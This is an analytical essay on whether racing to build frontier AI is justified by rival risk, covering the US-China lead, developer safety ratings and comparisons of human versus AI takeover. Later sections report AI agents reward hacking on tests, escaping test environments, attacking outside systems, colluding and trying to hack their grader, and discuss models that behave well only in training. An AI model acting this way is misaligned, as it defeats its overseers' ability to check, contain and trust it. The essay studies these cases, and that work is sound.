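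If this is right, a slowdown would reduce America's lead less than it seems, for two reasons. The first is how computing power turns into a lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American developers gave up half their computing power, the ratio would fall to eight and the lead from computing power to 9.75 months. Distillation might then erase half of that, or the same 6.5 months as before, leaving an actual lead of between three and five months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. The arithmetic supports that for a cut of one half, but a cut of three quarters would leave between nothing and about three months.

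The other reason is that followers need new models to copy. Suppose American companies kept developing at full speed but held each new model back for six more months of safety tests. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy each one, so the true gap might hold steady or even widen. As ChinaTalk says, this isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow just as fast. The delay would give testers more time without giving researchers any more before the most dangerous systems exist.

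Pacing is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much China would slow down. Suppose America halved its speed while it was seven months ahead. If China kept its present speed, it would catch up after 14 months, and America would have gained seven months of extra time. If China lost a quarter of its speed because it had less to copy, it would need 28 months to catch up, and America would gain 14. If China slowed by as much as America, it would never catch up. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. A seven-month lead can provide even one extra year only if China slows too.

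This also weakens the argument as some companies make it. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic imagines an authoritarian victory achieved "on the back of American compute". If Chinese progress depends so much on American chips and models, American developers and their government partly determine China's p.

### What a follower could do alone

Many people doubt that distillation explains as much as the Institute for Progress thinks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but people without that interest partly agree. Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports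 that Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before he joined OpenAI, said distillation could not explain the model's performance on its own. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues the other way. It notes that the gap has stayed at a few months since early 2025 and takes this as a sign of a regular cycle of copying and release. But we would also expect a steady gap if Chinese developers learned from published research, or if both countries added computing power at the same rate. The Institute for Progress had little evidence to calibrate its estimate of "about half", mainly experiments by DeepSeek, so the true figure could easily be a quarter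 or three quarters.

There will soon be better evidence of how much distillation matters, because American companies have begun to block it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models still keep pace in 2027, distillation mattered less than the Institute for Progress thinks. The test will be imperfect, though. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign servers. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but anyone who uses the model to write software can still see the code and the steps it took, and can run the code to check whether it works.

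New American chip rules will make the results even harder to interpret. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. VOA reports a warning from a person familiar with Moonshot that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all foreign computing power.

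The arithmetic above gives a smaller effect for China as a whole. Losing a quarter of its computing power would raise the American advantage from 16 times to about 21 times, which would extend the American lead by less than a month and a half. Moonshot would suffer far more than average because it relies heavily on foreign data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips they could use instead.

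Over a longer period China could replace what it loses. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Chinese developers have also made their own discoveries. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, says American developers have adopted several of their techniques. It still thinks pacing in America would probably slow open models elsewhere. ChinaTalk doubts that a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more inventive than Americans, since developers with more computing power can run more experiments.

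Advocates of racing worry most about recursive self-improvement. A follower with a model good enough to improve its successor would need the leader much less, and could speed up just when the leader had slowed down. None of the estimates above cover this case, because they all extrapolate from years in which people did most of the research. This possibility is the best reason to keep China's p high despite the evidence for drafting.

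### Whether China is in the same race

The comparative-risk argument depends on a rival building the technology even if no one else leads. The record of Chinese models since 2023 shows only how well Chinese developers follow a leader. A rival that would match any given American capability within months might not reach it, or even try, without an American lead to follow.

Chinese companies catch up quickly. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long". By Raschka's measure, Tang was right, because Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled an updated version of Fable in early November. But industry insiders told the newsletter aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the other Chinese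 companies close most of the remaining gap by refining it. If so, China's ability to lead may depend on very few companies. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes some industry insiders who doubt that China will lead and think American companies have stronger systems that they haven't shown.

Chinese companies also have their own reasons to keep going. According to Hindustan Times, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek are unprofitable and need regular releases to raise money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI. Such companies might continue even if American developers stopped, though they might struggle to fund work that went beyond what anyone else had done.

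The Chinese government's aims look different. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy uses AI, but none for reaching superintelligence first. Beijing has also in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington had approved for sale, to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would win everything would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing may expect a longer race and want its own chip supply for it, but that would still make a sudden Chinese push for superintelligence less likely in the next year or two.

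The Chinese government may even hold its own companies back. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses how the Communist Party could respond when a Chinese model can cause as much havoc in computer networks as Mythos could, with options including a licensing system, a lockdown, and releasing the model without restrictions. The Party has its own reasons to fear such a model because it cares so much about control.

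Qian thinks Americans misjudge the contest because they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says that a country could win without superintelligence by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that China already leads there, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. This may be a good reason for America to release open models, but it does little to support the comparative-risk argument, because a Chinese company can dominate that market with models several months behind the best, without ever building the most dangerous systems.

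How America slows down could also affect whether others would build it anyway. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate over slowing down as another plan to contain China. Their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants both slower progress and tighter controls on chips. In the same week, the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Each government can cite the other's statements as proof that the other will not stop.

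For China, then, p is high for matching today's American models within a year or so. It is lower and much less certain for building far more powerful systems without an American lead to follow. Anyone justifying the risk from those later systems has to argue for that second estimate.

### The feared German bomb

The Manhattan Project began with the same premise. Physicists who had fled from Hitler feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany had a military uranium project by the autumn of 1939. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had gone to work in Liverpool that year, concluded that the only defence against a German bomb was the threat of retaliation with an Allied one. He joined the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944.

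By then Germany had given up on building a bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg met Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who came away believing that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists went on with a small reactor programme. That same summer, when Compton was weighing the risk of setting fire to the atmosphere, the American effort was growing into an industrial programme that employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The Allies kept racing Germany for two years after it had stopped, and neither side knew what the other was doing.

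The Allies sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. The papers convinced him that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Some officials still had doubts until the following spring, when the mission captured the German reactor and most of the leading scientists.

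The news did not stop the project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and by then the purpose was to defeat Japan, which nobody feared would build its own bomb. Rotblat later wrote that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said at a private dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained that he no longer had any reason to be at Los Alamos once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. He left at the end of 1944 and is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. He recalled that most colleagues who shared his worries stayed, often out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, or feared for their careers.

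Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not slow the work. It could hardly have persuaded others to leave, because the authorities asked him to keep his reason secret, and he told colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Other scientists could replace Rotblat, but if the Allies had stopped the whole project in 1942, no other country would have had a bomb before the end of the war.

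The Soviet Union did eventually build an atomic bomb. Its scientists had been working on a small scale since 1943, and Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Moscow.

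## Whether the alternative would be less safe

Even if someone else would certainly build the technology, a developer makes the world safer by leading only if it is more careful than whoever would take its place. In the formula, its own risk, r, must be lower than the rival's, q. Nobody can calculate either number, so developers who believe they are safer than their rivals rely on evidence that outsiders can observe, such as which companies test their models for dangerous abilities, which give independent evaluators access, and how their models behave.

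### How outsiders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts used it to grade each company in six areas, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the Institute averaged the grades.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored only the written policies in which companies explain how they would manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

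The table below compares the two ratings. The December 2025 scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" is the area closest to catastrophe as defined here. It covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Developer | Index score, December 2025 | Index score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | SaferAI score for written policy |
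|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | 20% |
| Meta (US) | 1.10 | 1.32 | F | 21% |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | no policy |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | no policy |
| xAI (US) | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | no policy |

The three leading American companies are well ahead of the three Chinese ones, and the gap grew in the first half of 2026. Some of that growth may come from changes in the method, since the Institute added two indicators and one expert between editions. Stelling and colleagues couldn't score the Chinese companies. Z.ai promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety policy but has not done so, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never made that promise.

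Nationality explains only part of the ranking. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. On harm from existing products, the experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F. The French company Mistral came last overall with 0.33. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI. Mistral's models are open-weight, as are those of the three Chinese companies. That lets outsiders study a model closely, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

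These ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency, that it has to take official statements as true, and that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft. The four companies that didn't answer its survey also have the four lowest scores, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. No indicator measures the share of staff or computing power that a developer devotes to safety, and the closest substitute is a record of published safety research.

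Chinese law may also require companies to do things that a company in California would announce as voluntary commitments. The Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. They still concluded that the Chinese scores mostly reflected the legal environment and that leaving everything to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

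Taken at face value, the scores support the argument much more for some developers than for others, and only the highest-scoring company can say that every alternative is less careful. Anthropic's most likely replacements, OpenAI and Google, score 0.38 and 0.65 points lower than it does. DeepSeek scores 2.19 points lower but is a much less likely replacement. xAI's most likely replacements all score at least three times as high as it does, so by this measure its r is larger than q.

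Even the top company does badly on existential risk, which matters most here. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for it, and ranked them above the others because of their research and support for outside researchers. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A developer that has never stated how much risk it would accept can't easily show that it is within that limit.

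### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its result by publishing a better document. In one test for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security start-up Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by finding a way to pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that reward hacking matters because models often learn it in training and may keep doing it when the stakes are higher.

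OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. But two closed American models had the highest rates, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

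Google's case shows how fast a developer can change. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8% of runs, although Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, still cheated in 18.6%. This suggests that the rate depends a great deal on choices in training, which supports the belief that care makes a difference. It also means that a company's place in the index, where Google came third, is a poor guide to any particular model.

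Defences against misuse vary just as much. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology" and reports that the cost of breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading American models.

So developers differ in ways that independent testers can measure, but it is uncertain whether these differences carry over to far more capable systems. A model that rarely cheats on office tasks may behave well in general, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only then.

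### The agents that left their test environments

Between July and September 2026, three of the four best-rated companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped their test environments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the agents had been communicating and working together.

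The companies disclosed these incidents after the Future of Life Institute had stopped gathering evidence, so they didn't affect the grades, though they would probably have lowered them. The developers with the most elaborate safety policies had failed at the quite basic task of keeping a system under test inside the test. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they are evidence against putting r near zero for a careful developer.

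The disclosed cases are weaker evidence about the gap between r and q. A company that ran fewer tests, or did not look closely at what its agents had done, would have had nothing to disclose, so other developers' silence is not evidence that they contain their agents better. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how many test runs produced them. Four cases in a thousand runs would be alarming, but four in ten million might be a better record than any other developer's.

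The incidents also happened where outsiders see least. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and that this testing finished after staff were already using the model widely. If the most dangerous period comes before release, a rating based on released models and published documents misses most of it.

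On September 29, 2026, the heads of six American companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who called it morally binding. According to Mascellino, they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all of it. If every signatory kept to the accord, the danger would probably fall, and so would the differences in safety between the American companies. Each would then have less reason to say that it must lead because the others are careless.

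### Whether anyone can do it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it hardly matters how AI companies rank on safety. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose or check what goals the systems end up with. Methods that seem to work on weaker systems may fail once an AI is capable enough to resist correction, and nobody would get a second attempt.

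*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, says that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If so, r and q are both close to 1. It adds that even if it were possible, today's companies would get it wrong, given the "level of competence and seriousness" they show. Better management could address the incompetence, but only new science could address the claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, and ratings of existing practices don't directly test that claim.

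They also think Anthropic has a good reputation because observers grade it "on a curve". In a normal industry, they write, nobody would praise the restraint of a company that knowingly endangered billions of lives. The index partly supports this view, since its experts graded companies against fixed standards and gave none higher than a C+.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't count on the most dangerous companies to drop out of the AI race through incompetence, because cutting corners often helps a company succeed. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw they knew about. Both companies remain giants in very competitive industries. In July 2025, xAI won a contract from the US Defense Department while its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

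This point helps the comparative-risk argument, since a careful developer has reason to stay ahead if reckless rivals can win. But the careful developer sells in the same market and faces the same temptation to be reckless. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei answers the wider objection by arguing that the probability of disaster depends on developers' choices and is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He says that misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them, and that loss of control depends on how carefully it trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI systems would be among the best defences against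 carelessly built ones. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

The disagreement is about how much careful developers can achieve with existing methods. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that training choices change how often a model cheats at office work and still think that none would let developers control a superintelligence. Amodei's examples are all things that developers can do to present models, so he has to assume that the same kinds of work will keep working as the models improve.

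### How the benefit depends on difficulty

Careful developers reduce the danger most when making AI safe is hard but possible. If it is easy, careless developers will succeed too, and if it is close to impossible, careful ones will also fail.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 25% has odds of 1 to 3. Suppose that careful practice always divides the odds of catastrophe by three. A risk of 25% then falls to odds of 1 to 9, which is 10%. (These happen to be the two ends of the range that Amodei has given for the chance that AI causes a civilisation-level catastrophe, though he did not mean them as a comparison between developers.)

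The table applies the same rule at five levels of difficulty, using illustrative numbers. The last column shows how likely it must be that someone else will build before building becomes the better choice, if the rival's success would be just as good (v = 1) and waiting would lose a tenth of the value of success (u = 0.9). It is calculated from the formula for the tolerable-risk threshold.

| Risk under a careless developer (q) | Risk under a careful developer (r) | Reduction in percentage points | Lowest p at which building is better |
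|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7 | any |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 | any |
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 81% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 98% |

The reduction is largest, at about 27 points, when the careless developer's risk is 63%. Near either end it almost disappears.

In the bottom row, the careful developer nearly triples the chance of success, from 1% to 2.9%. Someone certain that a rival would build should still prefer the careful developer. But to justify building, that developer would have to be 98% sure of this, because even a small chance that nobody builds for now is worth more than a 2.9% chance of success. Disliking the rival's world changes little, because if v were 0.5 instead of 1 and the rival were certain to build, the gain from building would rise only from 1.9 points to 2.4. In this sense, the builder's identity matters little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right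 about the difficulty.

The top rows apply to a developer who is optimistic about safety. In those rows, r is below the loss from waiting, so the case for building rests on the benefits of AI rather than on any rival. The developer's greater care adds less than one point in the first row.

A developer who doesn't know how hard the problem is should average the risk reductions across the possibilities, not use the reduction for its average risk. Suppose it thinks a careless developer's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%. The average risk is 50%, but a careful developer would reduce it by only about 9 points on average, compared with 25 for someone sure that the risk is 50%. Two people can therefore give the same estimate of the risk and disagree widely about how much a careful developer would reduce it.

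The factor of three is only a guess. Amodei's hope that careful choices can make the risk very small implies a much larger factor. To bring a risk of 50% down to 1%, care would have to divide the odds by 99. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the factor close to one, at least until somebody discovers much better methods.

Repeated exposure can also close the gap. Suppose an agent has ten independent chances to cheat. At Astra's rate of 0.8%, it would have about an 8% chance of cheating at least once. At the Claude models' rate of 4.1%, it would have a 34% chance. After a thousand chances, both are practically certain to have cheated. If a single failure among a great many opportunities is enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer whose systems fail a fifth as often only delays it.

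### What would show that care lowers the risk

Outsiders could learn most from counting the same failures in the same way at every company. For the 2026 incidents, that would mean counting how often agents left their test environments per thousand comparable runs. If this happened clearly less often at well-rated companies, that would be some evidence that the ratings reflect danger as well as paperwork.

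Until recently, nobody outside the companies could have collected such figures. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and he says Anthropic has begun working with them. According to Anthropic's October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit METR and three other organisations, each for an agreed range of work. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

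METR now works inside two competing developers, so it could compare them, but whether it can publish the results depends on what each company agrees to. A finding that embarrassed either company would be a good test of the arrangement.

Evaluators could also test whether safety teams can find unknown problems by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking each company's team to discover it. If Amodei is right that control depends partly on looking inside a model, the companies with the best research should succeed more often.

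Such results would carry more weight if they held up as models improved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to break down at some level of ability, so good results on today's models do little to persuade them. If a method kept working through several generations, on models that could handle much longer tasks and knew more about how their makers test them, a fair-minded reader should move towards Amodei's view. If cheating fell for two generations and then rose again despite the same precautions, the reader should move towards the other view. Neither result could settle what would happen with a superintelligence, because the breakdown Yudkowsky and Soares fear might come only once, when models reach that level.

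How a developer responds to the safety problems it finds also matters. A company that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway is no safer than one that never looked. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is slight evidence in its favour, though outsiders can't check it.

None of this would yet tell us much about Chinese developers, because the agreements for embedded evaluators cover only American companies. Outsiders can read what Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish and test their released models, but that reveals little about how the companies handle models before release.

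## Whether a world under another controller would be worse

A rival could build AI safely and then use it to rule everyone else. In the formula, v represents this worry, and a low enough v can justify a developer going ahead even if it is more dangerous than its rival. But people who use the comparative-risk argument usually describe a terrible future under the rival without saying how low v would be.

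### The case against an authoritarian winner

Amodei has made the case in the most detail. Early in 2026 he wrote that today's dictatorships are limited in how repressive they can be, because they need people to carry out their orders and most people will refuse orders that are too extreme. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with powerful AI might not need human troops. Amodei expects four tools to matter most: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human adviser could give.

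He also gives reasons to think such rule would last. The leading country could use its AI to build better AI, so its lead might keep growing. Citizens of a dictatorship would need AI of similar power to defend against these tools, and they would not have it. Even if several powers balanced each other, each could keep repressing its own people. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that it already uses against the Uyghurs.

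Amodei's September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), applies this to the race. He writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first claim is about q, and only the second is about v. The first is also generous to the American companies, three of which had just disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments.

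American officials go further. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports a speech of September 8, 2026, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away. Taken literally, this puts v at 0, the same as extinction. Bessent was probably not proposing a theory of acceptable risk, and the newspaper thought he was answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. But a government that took his words literally, and was certain that China would build, would have no reason to slow down for any level of risk. President Trump, who also says that America must not lose to China, has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*.

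### From a lead to lasting rule

A Chinese lead in AI would make v very low only if it gave China abilities that decide wars or political struggles, if China used them to rule other countries, and if nobody could later end that rule.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, better cyber defences or AI at work in more of its factories. Bauschard says a lead matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by allowing cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from. He doesn't count a higher test score as such a lead. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews as well as AI. This point partly works against his argument, because China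 makes most of the world's small drones and might need a smaller lead in AI than America would to gain the same military advantage.

It also matters which race a country is trying to win. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, separated the commercial race, which he thought America could win, from the race to superintelligence, which "cannot be won – only survived". He thought the AI itself might win that second race. He wanted America to compete hard with China and still talk to it about a verifiable deal on superintelligence.

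Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The two fears are compatible, since nobody knows which will come true. But a lead of a few months is most likely to become permanent if AI starts improving itself very fast, which is also when any developer is most likely to lose control. A developer therefore can't justify a low v by assuming a runaway race and a low r by assuming a calm one. If the risk is 90% whoever leads, the developer's project is worth 0.1. Abstaining is then equally good if it gives a one in nine chance that nobody builds for now (with u at 0.9), even if the rival's world is worth nothing.

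A government's treatment of its own people is also weak evidence that it would try to rule others. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China, and that this repression may be the default outcome there. If it would happen even with America in the lead, it makes the future worse whichever country leads, so a developer can't count all of it as a reason against abstaining.

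Bad regimes can end, as Nazi rule did after 12 years and the Soviet Union did after about 70, whereas extinction is permanent. But past regimes fell through war, economic failure, the deaths of leaders or the refusal of subordinates to obey, and AI could weaken every one of these causes. In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter took comfort in the fact that dictators sleep, age and die. Another replied that a dictator with powerful AI might not need sleep and might even become immortal.

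The table below gives illustrative numbers for these steps. It assumes that China is certain to build (p = 1) with a 30% chance of catastrophe, that a Chinese lead without domination is worth 0.95, and that permanent domination is worth 0.1. In the last column, domination has a 50% chance of being replaced by a world worth 0.9, which raises its value to 0.5.

| Chance that a lead becomes domination | Threshold if domination is permanent | Threshold if it may end |
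|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 65% |
| 50% | 63% | 49% |
| 20% | 45% | 40% |
| 0% | 34% | 34% |

Someone who accepts every step of Amodei's case could therefore tolerate a 93% risk, but someone who doubts that a lead would become domination could tolerate little more than China's own 30%. Most of the difference comes from a forecast about military power, a subject in which AI developers have no special expertise.

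### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

A developer who races against a would-be dictator accepts some chance of an AI takeover to prevent a human one. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) considers which would be worse. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He calls the piece a rough research note and gives no numerical estimates.

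He starts by comparing an ordinary person with an ordinary AI, neither of which has seized power. He thinks current AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and everyday life often does too. Developers reward their models for being helpful, harmless and honest, and they can watch a model far more closely than society watches a person.

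He then supposes that one of them has taken over the world, which is evidence about its character. For an AI the evidence is bad, because its makers were trying to prevent a takeover. An AI also has more room to be bad. Most people want recognisable things such as friendship and pleasure, but nobody knows how far the goals of future AI systems might stray from these. So AI systems could be better than people on average, but those that seized power could still be worse than the people who did.

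AI systems could have better values than people on average, while the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do. As a made-up example, suppose we score everyone's values, with higher scores being better. People average 50 with a standard deviation (the usual distance from the average) of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If the scores follow bell curves and only those who score below 30 seize power, about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems would do so. Those people would average 26, and those AI systems 14.

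Davidson thinks this picture is partly wrong because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. An AI might have kind goals and still take over because its training had failed to make it accept human control. A takeover would then be strong evidence of disobedience but weaker evidence of bad goals.

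We can add this to the example by assuming that the least rule-abiding 2% of people and 16% of AI systems seize power, and by choosing a correlation between respect for rules and good values. If the correlation is 0.3 for AI systems and 0.9 for people, the AI systems that seize power score 46 on average and the people score 29. The AI systems' average stays higher until their correlation reaches about 0.7. So which group is better depends on whether training that fails to make an AI obedient also fails to make it kind, and nobody has measured that for systems able to take over the world.

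Davidson thinks people who seize control of the world are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some people also enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely of AI. He allows that a secure ruler with plenty of everything has less reason to mistreat anyone. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, unless the ruler follows an AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

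The weakest part of his case is the step from today's friendly chatbots to future agents. He concedes that developers will train future systems more on tasks that computers score automatically, which rewards success rather than kindness. His worry looks better founded now than it did in January 2025. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them.

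### What Davidson's critics said

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent futures with enormous suffering. The commenter recalled that people there had often discussed the question, and that various LessWrong users had also considered it and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson's arguments left the commenter with the same opinion, though with a good deal of uncertainty.

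Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to train models more on the results of their actions, as OpenAI did with o1, and thought this would make alignment harder. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment changed how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely. Hubinger answered that it changed both, because it also affects what values an AI would have when it took over.

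Another critic doubted that an AI's good behaviour in training was evidence of good values. A capable enough system, the critic argued, would behave well whatever it wanted, because doing so earned it the reward and kept its options open. If so, Davidson can't assume from the start that AI systems are better than people on average. A takeover would then add little evidence that an AI's values were bad, because they probably were already.

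The longest exchange was about extinction. A critic argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI with unpredictable goals could easily cause extinction as a side effect. Someone replied that we have no evidence about how people with unlimited power would behave, because nobody has ever had it. They added that conquerors kept others alive partly because they needed them, and a dictator who could replace everyone with AI might not bother. The critic answered that, beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, even if only their fear. The other person replied that AI companions might satisfy a dictator just as well. Neither could offer much evidence, but the critic had the stronger argument on one point, that a dictatorship with living subjects can still change.

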